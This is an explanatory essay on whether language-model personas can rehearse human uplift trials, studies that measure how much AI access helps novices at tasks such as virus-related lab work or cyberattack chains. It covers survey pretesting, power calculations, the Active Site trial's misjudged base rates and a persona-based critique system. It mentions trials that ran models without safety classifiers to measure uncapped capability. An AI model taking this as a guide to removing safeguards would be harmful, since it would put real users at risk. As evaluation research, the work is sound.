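# Using simulated participants to pre-test human uplift trials: what LLM personas can and cannot show

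## What are silicon samples, pretests and human uplift trials?

A human uplift trial is an experiment that measures how access to an AI model changes people's performance at a task. Researchers randomly divide participants into two groups, give one group the model, and compare the results. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that such trials increasingly inform decisions about governing and releasing new models. They discussed 16 trials with the researchers involved, and seven of these examined, at least partly, whether a model could help an attacker do serious harm.

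The trials are slow and expensive. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that one eight-week laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. AI companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. A confusing instruction, or a task that nobody can finish, can spoil a trial of that size, and by the time the researchers notice, they may have no money left to repeat it. Researchers are therefore interested in rehearsing trials on language models that play the participants. The idea comes from survey research, where people have tried simulated respondents for several years and have tested questionnaires on real ones for much longer.

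### Silicon samples

A silicon sample is a set of answers that a language model produces while playing many different people, and that researchers use in place of human answers or alongside them. Each of those people exists only as a persona: a description that the researcher gives to the model, which then answers or acts as that person. An invented example, with a question attached, might read:

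> You are a 20-year-old history student in Leeds. You gave up science at sixteen and have never worked in a laboratory. You use an AI chatbot about once a week, mostly to tidy up essays. How confident are you that you could follow a written laboratory procedure without help? Choose one: not at all, slightly, fairly, very. Add a sentence explaining your choice.

The model might reply, "Slightly. I can follow a recipe, but I wouldn't know what half the equipment was for." The researcher records "slightly", replaces the student with, say, a 41-year-old electrician who brews beer at home, and asks the same question again. After a thousand personas, the researcher has a thousand answers that look like ordinary survey data, with an average, a spread and differences between groups.

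Personas vary widely in detail. Some are only a list of demographic facts. *UnexpectedParrots* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) starts from such a list and has a language model add a short life story. One persona is a 63-year-old tatami maker who left school at fifteen to sweep floors in his master's workshop. The researchers put each question to the model separately and show it only the persona's last three answers. They also cite Park and colleagues, who based personas on two-hour interviews with a thousand real people.

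Even a single persona's answers can vary. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each word fragment) and draws one, so the history student may say "slightly" on one run and "not at all" on the next. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely words come up. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines the choice of temperature, model, amount of demographic detail and way of presenting the answer scale. Two researchers with the same questionnaire can make these choices differently and end up with different samples.

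Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "silicon sample" and the method in *Out of One, Many*. They turned each respondent's record from the American National Election Studies, a long-running US survey, into a short first-person backstory covering details such as race, age, party and church attendance. Then they had GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, complete sentences such as "In 2016, I voted for...".

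Starting from real respondents dealt with a problem of composition. The people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the public, so a model without a persona gives answers weighted towards whoever wrote most of its training text. In symbols, the share of people who give answer V is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

where B stands for a type of background, P(B) for how common that type is, and P(V | B) for how often people of that type give the answer. Suppose 30% of people under forty and 60% of older people favour some measure, and the model has learned both figures correctly, but from text of which the under-forties wrote 80%. With no persona it will favour the measure 36% of the time. If half the personas are under forty, as in the population, the figure rises to the correct 45%. The repair works on P(B) alone. If the model is wrong about what people of a given background think,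 a representative set of personas will reproduce the error faithfully.

Whether the model is right about that is a question of algorithmic fidelity, Argyle and colleagues' term for how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model's output match those in human groups. They propose four criteria. Readers should be unable to tell the generated answers from human ones. Readers should also be able to infer the persona's background from the answer. The answer should follow naturally from the prompt in form and content. Finally, the associations between variables, such as church attendance and voting, should resemble those in human data. Argyle and colleagues set no numerical pass mark for any of these criteria and call for repeated support across different data sources, measures and groups.

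GPT-3 did well by these standards. In one test, 2,873 people evaluated short lists of words describing Democrats or Republicans, and thought 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the GPT-3 lists were written by humans. In the voting study, Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote in 2016 was 43.2% in the silicon sample and 47.7% among the human respondents. For 2020, the silicon sample's figure was too high, at 47.2% compared with 41.2%.

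The match was close mainly for people whose backstory nearly gave away their vote. For strong partisans, whose backstories stated their party and ideology, the simulated vote agreed with the real person's vote 97% of the time. For pure independents, agreement was between 53% and 62%, depending on the year, and random guessing would give about 50%. Argyle and colleagues do not claim that the method can simulate a particular individual. They suggest that once researchers have established fidelity for a given model and topic, they can use silicon samples to try out question wordings and draft analysis plans before collecting human data. Much of the appeal is the low cost, as one of their studies cost $29 to run on GPT-3.

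Results since then have been mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies, which found that silicon samples were faithful on some outcomes but misrepresented groups on others. Samples from a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, still diverged meaningfully from the human samples in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026).

### Pretests and pilots

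A pretest checks, before data collection, whether people understand the questions and instructions as the researchers intended. Its standard method is the cognitive interview, which survey methodologists and psychologists developed together in the 1980s. *Cognitive Interviewing* (Willis, 1999) explains the method using a model by the psychologist Roger Tourangeau, in which answering a question takes four steps. The respondent must understand the question, recall the relevant facts, decide what to report and how much effort and honesty to put into it, and fit the answer to the options given.

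A respondent can go wrong at any step, and the answer alone seldom shows where. In a think-aloud interview, the respondent therefore describes their thinking as they answer. In Willis's example, a person is asked how often they talked to a doctor in the past twelve months. They wonder whether to count a neighbour who happens to be a doctor, the children's paediatrician and a chiropractor, are unsure whether one visit to a specialist fell within the year, and never arrive at a number. Most of this difficulty is in understanding the question, though the doubt about the date is a problem of recall. In the real survey, the same person would probably have given a number, and the researchers would have had no sign of the difficulty behind it.

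Interviewers can also probe more directly. *Cognitive Interviewing*, a guide from the CDC, the US public health agency, has a sample probe for each step: what the respondent thinks a term means, how they remembered something, how sure they are, and how they picked their answer. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, still finds the four-step model productive but recommends supplementing it with approaches that stress motivation and the social side of the interview, since a respondent may understand a question but be too bored to think about it.

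A pretest needs few people. One draft question in Willis's guide asked how far people travel for health care but offered answers in hours, and all four people interviewed had trouble with it. If a fault affects a share p of people, the chance that at least one of n interviewees runs into it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten interviews therefore have a 94% chance of revealing a fault that affects one person in four, but only a 40% chance for one that affects one person in twenty, so small pretests often miss unusual misreadings. Willis considers four interviews enough for an early round and more than twelve to fifteen seldom necessary, with the questionnaire revised between rounds. CDC says a whole study typically involves 20 to 50 people.

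Willis warns against using laboratory interviews to estimate rates. A problem that appears in 25% of them won't necessarily appear in 25% of field interviews, partly because researchers choose interviewees for their usefulness rather than at random. Small samples also give imprecise estimates. If two people out of ten succeed at a task, the true success rate could reasonably lie between 6% and 51%. With twenty out of a hundred, the range narrows to between 13% and 29%.

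A pilot is a small rehearsal of the whole study that tests the procedures and estimates the quantities researchers need for planning. Teare, Dimairo and colleagues (2014), in *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, simulated thousands of pilots of different sizes to see when extra participants stop adding much precision. They recommend at least 70 people for estimating the spread of a score, and 60 to 100 for estimating how often an event occurs in one group. If the main outcome is a yes or no, a two-group pilot may need 120. Many full uplift trials are smaller than that, and the median among the 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed was 110 participants.

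### Human uplift trials

Suppose 200 adults who have never repaired a bicycle each receive one with a snapped gear cable and have two hours to fix it. Half of them, chosen at random, form the control arm and can use the internet as usual. The other half, the AI arm, can use both the internet and an AI model. A mechanic who does not know who had the model then checks whether the gears work. In the control arm, 20 of the 100 people succeed, compared with 30 in the AI arm.

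Trials about dangerous skills have the same structure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes in full the laboratory trial that METR costed. The trial had 153 novices, people with minimal laboratory experience, and compared those who had only the internet with those who also had AI models. The control arm can be hard to define. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests in chemistry and biology, describes the usual control group as having basic internet access and no AI tools, but notes that participants may use commercial AI tools after hours. Paskov and colleagues found that some trials gave the control arm access to human experts or other software, which changes what the comparison means.

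Uplift is the gap between the two arms, and researchers express it in two ways. As a difference, the uplift in the bicycle trial is 10 percentage points. As a ratio it is

U = performance with AI / performance without AI,

which here comes to 1.5. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend the ratio because it has no units and so allows comparison between tasks with different scoring. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, for instance, report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the control arm. The difference and the ratio can leave quite different impressions of the same trial, as some invented results show:

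| Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 10 points | 1.2 |
| 20% | 30% | 10 points | 1.5 |
| 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3 |
| 0% | 5% | 5 points | infinite |

Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model lets people do something they could not do before. But in a small trial, the ratio may be infinite only because nobody in the control arm happened to succeed. If the control arm has 50 people, each with a 2% chance of success, this will happen 36% of the time.

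Paskov and colleagues call "uplift" a misnomer because the word implies an improvement and some trials find none. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers the neutral "treatment effect". AI access can also make people worse at a task, which makes the difference negative and U less than 1. The same guidelines distinguish these trials from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful output from a model. Red-teaming looks for the worst case and does not measure how much better an ordinary user would do with the model than without it.

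The number of people a trial needs depends on the base rate, the between-person variance and the size of the effect the researchers want to detect. The base rate is the share of the control arm that succeeds, which is 20% in the bicycle example. Between-person variance is how much people differ from one another. Two groups can both average 50 points on a test, but the variance is low if everybody scores close to 50 and high if half score 20 and half score 80.

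Together with the number of participants, these determine the trial's power, which is the probability that it detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. Suppose the AI model raises success at bicycle repair from 20% to 30%. With 100 people in each arm and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the trial would have only about a 37% chance of detecting this improvement. It would need about 290 people in each arm to reach the conventional 80% power. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% for safety studies because they consider overlooking a dangerous model worse than a false alarm.

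### Four things a rehearsal might supply

A team might rehearse the bicycle trial on personas for any of four purposes, and each requires something very different from the simulation.

The least demanding use of simulated participants is to find faults in the study materials. For example, the instructions may not say whether the brakes count, or a survey question may allow two readings. Hazra and colleagues argue that personas need not be accurate for this purpose, because a question that people can read in several incompatible ways is defective no matter who came up with the readings. If a persona raises a false alarm, the team spends a few minutes thinking about it.

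Predicting the average effect (the 10 points or the ratio of 1.5) is more demanding, because the personas' successes and failures must match those of real people, at least in aggregate, in both arms. Individual errors may cancel out, and Argyle and colleagues mostly tested this kind of aggregate agreement.

Errors that cancel out in the average can still distort the spread between people. A simulation in which every persona is a middling mechanic could get the average exactly right but understate the spread, and so mislead the team about how many participants to recruit. Whether simulated respondents are too alike is an empirical question that an accurate average cannot settle.

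A trial may also include rare extremes, such as the one novice in a hundred who fixes the gears in ten minutes with the model's help. In misuse research, these people may matter more than everyone else in the trial because, as Paskov and colleagues point out, policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour rather than average effects. They are also the hardest part of a silicon sample to check, because a human sample of ordinary size contains only a handful of them, if any. Personas are cheap enough to run by the hundred thousand, but if the model simulating the participants never produces such a novice, a larger silicon sample won't contain one either.

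## What must designers of an uplift trial know in advance, and where have they guessed wrong?

Before an uplift trial starts, its designers have to settle several things that they can know for certain only after running it. The table lists seven of them, using the bicycle trial from the previous section as the example.

| To settle in advance | In the bicycle trial | What a wrong guess can do |
|---|---|---|
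| Base rate | 20% succeed without AI | Leave too few successes, or too few failures, to compare |
| Smallest effect worth detecting | A rise from 20% to 30% | Make the trial too small to see an effect that matters |
| Spread of skill | A few people are handy, most are not | Make the estimate of uplift less certain than planned |
| Dropout | Some people give up after an hour | Lower the success rate, or bias the comparison if one arm loses more people |
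| Time limit | Two hours | Turn slow but capable people into failures |
| Task difficulty | One snapped cable | Produce a task that nobody, or everybody, finishes |
| Success criterion | A mechanic finds that the gears work | Make success depend on the parts supplied instead of on skill |

The base rate depends on the task's difficulty, the time limit and the success criterion. With four hours instead of two, perhaps 35% of the beginners would fix the gears without AI. If the mechanic also insisted on working brakes, perhaps 5% would. A base rate from an earlier trial is a safe guide only if the new trial has the same task, time limit and success criterion. A very low base rate usually produces a floor effect, where almost nobody succeeds in either arm and the trial cannot detect a difference between them.

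The smallest effect worth detecting is a matter of judgement, but it also depends on the base rate. Vaccaro and colleagues want designers to plan for the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, and give a fivefold rise in success (U ≥ 5) as an example. From a base rate of 6%, that means reaching 30%. From 20%, it means everyone succeeds, and from any higher base rate it is impossible. Earlier results don't offer much guidance. The studies of harmful tasks in their review have ratios between 0.94 and 2.5, depending on the task and the model, and two of them had groups of only eight and ten people.

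*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that, before a trial begins, designers name a single primary outcome and the smallest effect the trial can detect. If nobody has measured a similar effect, they should plan for a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations between the arms. To convert that difference into points on a test, they need to know how much people's scores vary.

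The two sources use different thresholds for statistical significance. The guidelines set 0.005 for new claims, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents, while Vaccaro and colleagues keep the usual 0.05. At 80% power, the stricter threshold requires about 70% more participants. For a trial meant to find out whether a model is dangerous, 0.05 seems the better choice, because a false alarm leads to extra safeguards or a second trial, whereas a missed danger may lead to an irreversible release.

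### The Active Site trial

The best-documented wrong guesses come from a laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Over eight weeks, 153 novices had 39 four-hour sessions to work with harmless materials on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The primary outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

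To choose a sample size, the researchers assumed a success rate for each task in each arm and combined the rates. The table compares their assumptions with the results. (The observed rates for DNA assembly and virus production follow from the differences and ratios that they published.)

| Task | Assumed, without AI | Assumed, with AI | Observed, without AI | Observed, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
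| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | about 18% | about 16% |
| Producing virus | 42% | 63% | about 12% | about 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial needed about 75 people in each arm to have 90% power to detect a rise in success from 18.8% to 40.4%. Five of the 76 people in the control arm and four of the 77 with AI completed all three tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the control rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine successes, the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the control rate or raising it to about 2.6 times that rate.

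Hong and colleagues later recalculated the trial's power from the control arm's actual success rate. They express the effect as an odds ratio, where the odds are successes divided by failures. The trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which corresponds to a rise in success from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, a rise to about 17%. The improvement assumed in the original plan corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.9. So even if AI had multiplied the odds of success by as much as the researchers assumed, the wrong base rate would have cut the power from 90% to a little over 70%.

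Whether the trial was too small depends on how large an effect one is worried about. It could easily have missed a doubling, but it would almost certainly have detected a fivefold rise, the example Vaccaro and colleagues give, which would have taken the AI arm to 33%. A rise that large is well outside the confidence interval.

The errors varied widely between tasks. For growing cells, the assumed base rate of 53% was almost exactly right. Hong and colleagues nevertheless write that success without AI was much higher than they anticipated, since people traditionally learn this skill from a mentor and it was supposed to be difficult for novices. That is hard to reconcile with their own assumption. They more clearly misjudged how much AI would help. They had allowed for a gain of 5 percentage points and observed nearly 14, although even this fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059).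 For DNA assembly they had allowed for 27 points, and the AI arm did slightly worse than the control arm. They had thus assigned the biggest gain to the one core task on which AI brought none, and the smallest to the task on which it seems to have helped most, an error that recruiting more people would not have corrected.

#### Skill, dropout and time

The plan also included a guess about how strongly success at one task would correlate with success at another. If the tasks were independent, the assumed control-arm success rates would multiply to a 13% chance of completing all of them. Hong and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.40 between growing cells and producing virus, which raised the figure to 18.8%. They mention no correlation with DNA assembly, and 18.8% is the correct result only if they assumed none.

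In the trial, the same few people kept succeeding. Nine people in the control arm produced virus, and at least five of them also assembled the DNA, compared with about 18% of the whole arm. If the two skills were unrelated, only about two people would be expected to do both. These numbers are small, but the researchers' statistical models also predicted outcomes much better when they gave each participant their own skill level. The base rate for a chain of tasks therefore depends on how much people differ in skill as well as on how hard each task is.

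Scores on a reasoning test predicted success at growing cells, with each additional standard deviation nearly doubling the odds. Prior experience with biology or with language models had no detectable relationship to success, perhaps partly because everyone in the trial was a novice. Someone writing a persona would naturally mention experience, but few would think to include a reasoning test score.

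Dropout was also higher than planned. The researchers had aimed to recruit 160 people to end up with 150, but 25 of the 153 left early or missed too many sessions. The main analysis counted these 25 as failures, but that explains little of the shortfall in task completion. Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, only about 8% of the control arm and 6% of the AI arm completed all three tasks.

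The time limit could have affected the result more. The researchers estimate that half of the AI arm had succeeded at growing cells by day 31, and half of the control arm by day 45. A five-week trial would have ended between those two days. The researchers suggest that future trials may need to last longer, which would raise the base rate but might also give the control arm time to catch up.

#### Changes to the criteria

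Hong and colleagues also had to revise several definitions of success. Participants had to pass a test of measuring small volumes of liquid before moving on. So few passed that on the second day the researchers added a pass mark that allowed twice the error, and anyone who had not passed by day ten could move on anyway. Before anyone submitted a DNA sample, the researchers reduced the amount required, because the kit they had supplied could not produce that much. After the trial ended, they cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth, because participants had received too little material to reach the original amount. They also replaced the statistical test they had registered, which is unreliable when successes are rare.

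*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* rules out changing the measures during a study and, if a change is unavoidable, calls for both the original and the revised analysis. In this trial, the researchers did not know who was in which arm when they made the changes, so they could not have used them to favour one arm. The changes still matter for planning another trial because the 6.6% base rate applies only to the revised criteria. The problems with the kit and the materials did not arise from participants being novices, so one competent technician working with exactly what participants would receive would probably have found both.

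#### What the trial could still show

The most useful results came from measures finer than success or failure on the whole sequence. After seeing how low the completion rates were, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five of the trial's tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm completed the step. The probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

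These analyses make a modest benefit likely, though the researchers chose the pooled one post hoc. They are also a good reason to record intermediate steps in any trial with an uncertain base rate. The team had preregistered one milestone per task, but most came too late in the task to distinguish people who had made a good start from those who had hardly begun.

The researchers consulted experts and ran pilot tests, but both made the tasks look easier than they turned out to be for novices. They suggest that getting a realistic base rate may require larger pilots. Earlier hands-on laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer, and with a true base rate of 6.6%, a pilot of ten people has about a 50% chance of producing no successes. A pilot with the 60 to 100 people that Teare and colleagues recommend for estimating a rate would have been about as large as the control arm.

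### What forecasters expected

Some people guessed better than the trial's designers. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people what share of each arm would complete the three core tasks. Thirty were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists.

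| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Trial designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Every group expected AI to help more people finish, but overestimated how many would finish in each arm. Hong and colleagues see this as part of a wider pattern, citing evidence that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of social science interventions.

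The superforecasters' estimate of the base rate was nonetheless within two percentage points of the actual rate. If the designers had planned for a rise from 8% to 16%, they would have needed about 280 people in each arm instead of 75, by the same calculation. But they could not have used these forecasts, because Active Site first contacted the institute in August 2025, the trial's final month.

The survey is only weak evidence that knowing virology makes people worse at predicting how novices will perform. The effect is plausible, because people who have done a job for years may well forget how many ways there are to fail at it. But the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and when Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data, the order of the three groups held in a little over 75% of the samples. All the forecasts also concern a single trial.

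The ranking of the forecasters also depends on which quantity they are forecasting. The virologists' medians imply that AI multiplies the success rate by about 1.3, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the core tasks was 1.32, almost exactly the virologists' ratio, but the uncertainty is wide enough to include both. A forecaster can misjudge how hard a task is and still have a reasonable idea of how much AI helps, or judge the difficulty well and misjudge the uplift.

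After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters took a second survey. They now expected 7% of the AI arm to succeed if somebody repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and half of the forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. That range is very narrow given that it was based on nine successes and on models that would be out of date by then. If the control arm stayed at 6.6%, no affordable trial could detect the difference.

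### Different tasks, different mistakes

A floor effect also limited a trial about hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 people whom RAND, a US research institute, recruited for the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models. Half had AI tools, and everyone attempted three attack chains, exercises that cover an attack from beginning to end. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

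On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. This could mean that AI narrows the gap between the two groups, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. According to the same guidelines, comparing the effect in two groups requires about four times the sample needed for the main effect. A team that wants to know who benefits most therefore has to decide this before recruiting and budget for the larger sample.

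Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained the most on the first questions in each chain. They suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, or simply the motivation to keep going. As in the Active Site trial, the early steps provided information that the final outcome did not show.

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and two universities, found a far larger effect on biology problems solved at a computer. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. They report a 4.16-fold improvement, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. Their participants used several of the same models as the Active Site novices. A designer who used this effect to plan a laboratory trial would expect far too large a benefit.

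This result comes from a small number of people. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with AI and without it. Another 47, with scientific training and programming experience, worked in separate arms, and most completed a single task. For most question sets, only two people attempted each question. Alternating is efficient because each person serves as their own comparison, so differences in ability largely cancel out. But ten people give only a rough idea of how much novices vary, however many questions they answer. Some participants had also tested language models before, so they were novices in biology but not in AI.

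Zhang and colleagues report several faults in their materials. In a long virology exercise, they accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for the human participants. They also gave those participants a key research paper, and the AI arm scored no higher than the control arm (53% compared with 58%). They suspect that participants who had the paper no longer needed to search for information, a task AI might have helped with. Some participants found the questions from two other sets online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those sets early.

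Pretests and pilots are meant to catch mistakes like these. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends think-aloud interviews about the instructions, followed by a full rehearsal with people who will not take part in the main study. The rehearsal should include the technical set-up and a check that the task is neither too hard nor too easy. A careful reader could have noticed the missing section without attempting any virology, but people have to try an attack chain before designers can find out that almost nobody can finish it.

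### Who takes part, and with which tools

Designers also have to guess how well their participants will represent the people they want to study. Nobody can recruit actual attackers for a misuse study, so the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed used students, professionals and domain experts, whose motives and constraints are quite different. Even ordinary professionals can be hard to recruit. One interviewee who wanted to study how lawyers use AI settled for law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive.

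Participants' skill with AI also changes over time. An interviewee at an AI company expected little uplift for somebody who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Estimates of uplift therefore go out of date as people get used to the tools, even if the models stay the same. To reduce the differences between participants, Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training before assigning them to an arm. The guidelines also recommend measuring AI skill beforehand and, in trials with fewer than 500 people, balancing the arms on it. For practical reasons, Hong and colleagues balanced their arms only on whether people preferred morning or afternoon sessions, though the arms turned out similar in most other respects.

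The control arm's tools matter just as much. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that programmers had autocomplete long before they had AI assistants, so designers have to specify which of these the control arm keeps. They then have to enforce the rule, which is harder than in a drug trial, where the control group probably can't get the drug, because anyone with a phone can use a chatbot. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the laptops they supplied, but four of the 76 people in the control arm still reported using AI occasionally. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommended an amnesty at the end of a trial, so that participants can admit to using AI without penalty and researchers can exclude their data.

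The AI arm's tools may change as well. An interviewee preparing a cybersecurity study noticed a model refusing more requests after an update and could not go back to the earlier version. In the Active Site trial, participants gained access to two new models during the final weeks.

Refusals alone can make two trials hard to compare. In the RAND trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. Hong and colleagues arranged to use models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Their trial comes closer to measuring what the models could do for a novice, while the RAND trial measured what people could get out of models with safeguards in place. Either can be the right choice, but they may produce very different effect sizes and so require very different sample sizes.

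### Why a cheap rehearsal is attractive

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. In personal reflections on METR's website, a researcher who helped run it argues that finding skilled people, particularly people who can manage the practical side, is a bigger obstacle to running more such trials than money. The researcher points out that most of the cost is fixed, and that LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions for testing AI models, cost $2.9 million to create.

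The same researcher proposes in-depth trials about every six months to check the cheaper tests that companies run on each new model. On that schedule, a trial with a floor effect uses up one of the year's two chances to learn how much AI helps real people. A pilot large enough to estimate the base rate would need many of the same staff, the same laboratory and weeks of participants' time.

A team could run thousands of personas through the instructions without a laboratory or recruits. But the personas would have improved the Active Site plan only if they had failed at DNA assembly about as often as real novices did. The experts whom Hong and colleagues consulted did not foresee that failure rate, and the virologists in the forecasting survey were also too optimistic. Simulated novices may be too competent because much of a language model's training text about laboratory work was written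 by experts. If so, running more of them will only make the wrong base rate look more precise.

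## Can simulated respondents find faults in a study's questions and instructions?

A persona that is too good at laboratory work will spoil an estimate of the base rate, but it may still reveal that two of a trial's instructions contradict each other. Hazra and colleagues built a system called UnexpectedParrots to find such faults. They tested it on a misinformation survey that asked how often people had come across online content made or substantially altered with AI in the past 30 days. One persona knew little about AI and answered "not sure", reasoning that it would not recognise such content. Another knew a lot about AI and answered "often", because it would be good at spotting it. Both answers reflect the ability to detect AI content, but the researchers wanted to measure exposure to it. This flaw is clear even if neither persona resembles a real person. The answers alone would not have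 revealed it, because "not sure" and "often" both look like ordinary survey data.

A simulated pretest can only reveal faults that the personas bring up. Even if 50 personas all read a question the same way, real people may read it differently. Some possible readings would also never occur to a participant, and wording a question to exclude them all makes it long and tiresome. A simulated pretest is therefore worth running if it finds a good share of the faults that confuse real people, without raising so many needless objections that those faults are hard to pick out.

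### How UnexpectedParrots works

The researcher submits a draft of the study, including the questions, the instructions and a description of the target population. A language model converts the draft into a structured form without changing the wording. If the draft describes an image or text that participants should see but doesn't include it, the system stops with an error.

The system then creates 50 personas. The model that writes their life stories is not given the study, so it can't put hints at particular answers into the stories. A few personas are deliberately given characteristics that the questionnaire does not cover. The tatami maker, for example, learned his trade as an apprentice, which the survey does not list as an education option.

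Hazra and colleagues use an open model, GLM-5.2, because it shows the reasoning it generates before answering, typically about 430 words per question. The model receives each question separately, so each piece of reasoning belongs to a single answer. The persona has to choose one of the options even if none of them fits, as real respondents often do. In a survey about women's access to digital finance in Ethiopia, a persona that had already reported owning no phone was asked whether "that phone" had an active SIM card. It reasoned that none of the options really fitted and chose "no". In real data, that answer would look the same as one from a woman whose phone had an inactive card.

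A second model, the critic, then goes through the study question by question. It receives all 50 answers, the reasoning behind them and a list of common design errors, such as leading wording and questions that ask two things at once. For each fault, the critic explains the problem, quotes the relevant reasoning and rates the severity. It also suggests things the study could measure but doesn't, which Hazra and colleagues call missed opportunities.

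The researcher can accept or reject each criticism, change its severity or add a comment. In the final step, a model redrafts the wording using only the accepted criticisms. For the question about AI content, the model suggested asking about content that respondents believed was made with AI, whether or not they could be certain. People can report what they believed, but their answers still don't measure true exposure.

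Hazra and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning a model displays often fails to explain its answer. That would be a serious problem for anyone using personas to study how people make decisions, but it matters less for finding faults in questions, because the reasoning only has to show ways a question could be read.

### Did the personas add anything?

Hazra and colleagues compared the system with two alternatives on the misinformation survey, which had 42 questions, or 112 if each row of a grid counts separately. One alternative was a language model that simply read the design and looked for faults. The other was a pilot with six people recruited online, who received $25 each to answer the survey and criticise every question. Four of the paper's authors rated each criticism from 0 (wrong or out of scope) to 3 (ignoring it could seriously compromise the results).

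| Source | Criticisms of the questions | Mean quality (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and critic | 82 | 2.44 |
| Model reading the design only | 34 | 2.31 |
| Six paid respondents | 103 | 1.53 |

The small difference in average quality between the simulation and the plain reading was not statistically significant. However, counting only criticisms rated 2 or 3, the simulation found 49 faults that the plain reading missed, while the plain reading found 11 that the simulation missed. On the 14 questions that all three sources criticised, the simulation's criticisms also received higher ratings than those from either of the other sources.

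It is hard to tell how much of this advantage came from the personas. The critic ran on Claude Opus 4.8, whereas the plain reading used the older Opus 4.6. The critic also had a list of known errors and 50 sets of reasoning to use when examining each question. A list of 82 faults is likely to include many that a list of 34 leaves out, whatever made it longer. A cleaner test would run the same critic twice with the same instructions, but withhold the personas' reasoning the second time.

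The human pilot was a weak comparison. Hazra and colleagues are inconsistent about how many of the six respondents contributed. They say in one place that the comments came mainly from two people in each half of the sample, and in another that only two of the six gave any critical feedback. More importantly, the pilot asked respondents to diagnose the faults themselves, which is the interviewer's job in a cognitive interview, whereas the simulation used a capable model to do this. It would have been much fairer to give the same model six transcripts of real people thinking aloud.

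The ratings are also open to doubt because the raters had helped develop the system. The author who wrote the survey did not take part in the rating, and the raters agreed well with one another after several rounds of practice. But all of these numbers come from a single questionnaire.

#### What researchers did with the criticisms

A second study better shows how useful the criticisms are in practice. Twelve researchers brought their own study designs and received 521 criticisms, or about 43 each. They lowered a criticism's severity rating 199 times and raised it 51 times. The critic rated 46% of the faults in existing questions as highly severe, but only 21% still had that rating after the researchers' review. Slightly under half of these faults led to a revision.

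Researchers may be too lenient about their own designs, and those whose studies were already finished were less willing to change anything. Still, a false alarm that takes a few minutes becomes a burden when there are dozens of criticisms to read. Of the 11 researchers who answered a questionnaire about the system, five said reviewing its output took longer than reviewing the study on their own, and four said it took less time. Seven thought many or most of the criticisms identified real problems.

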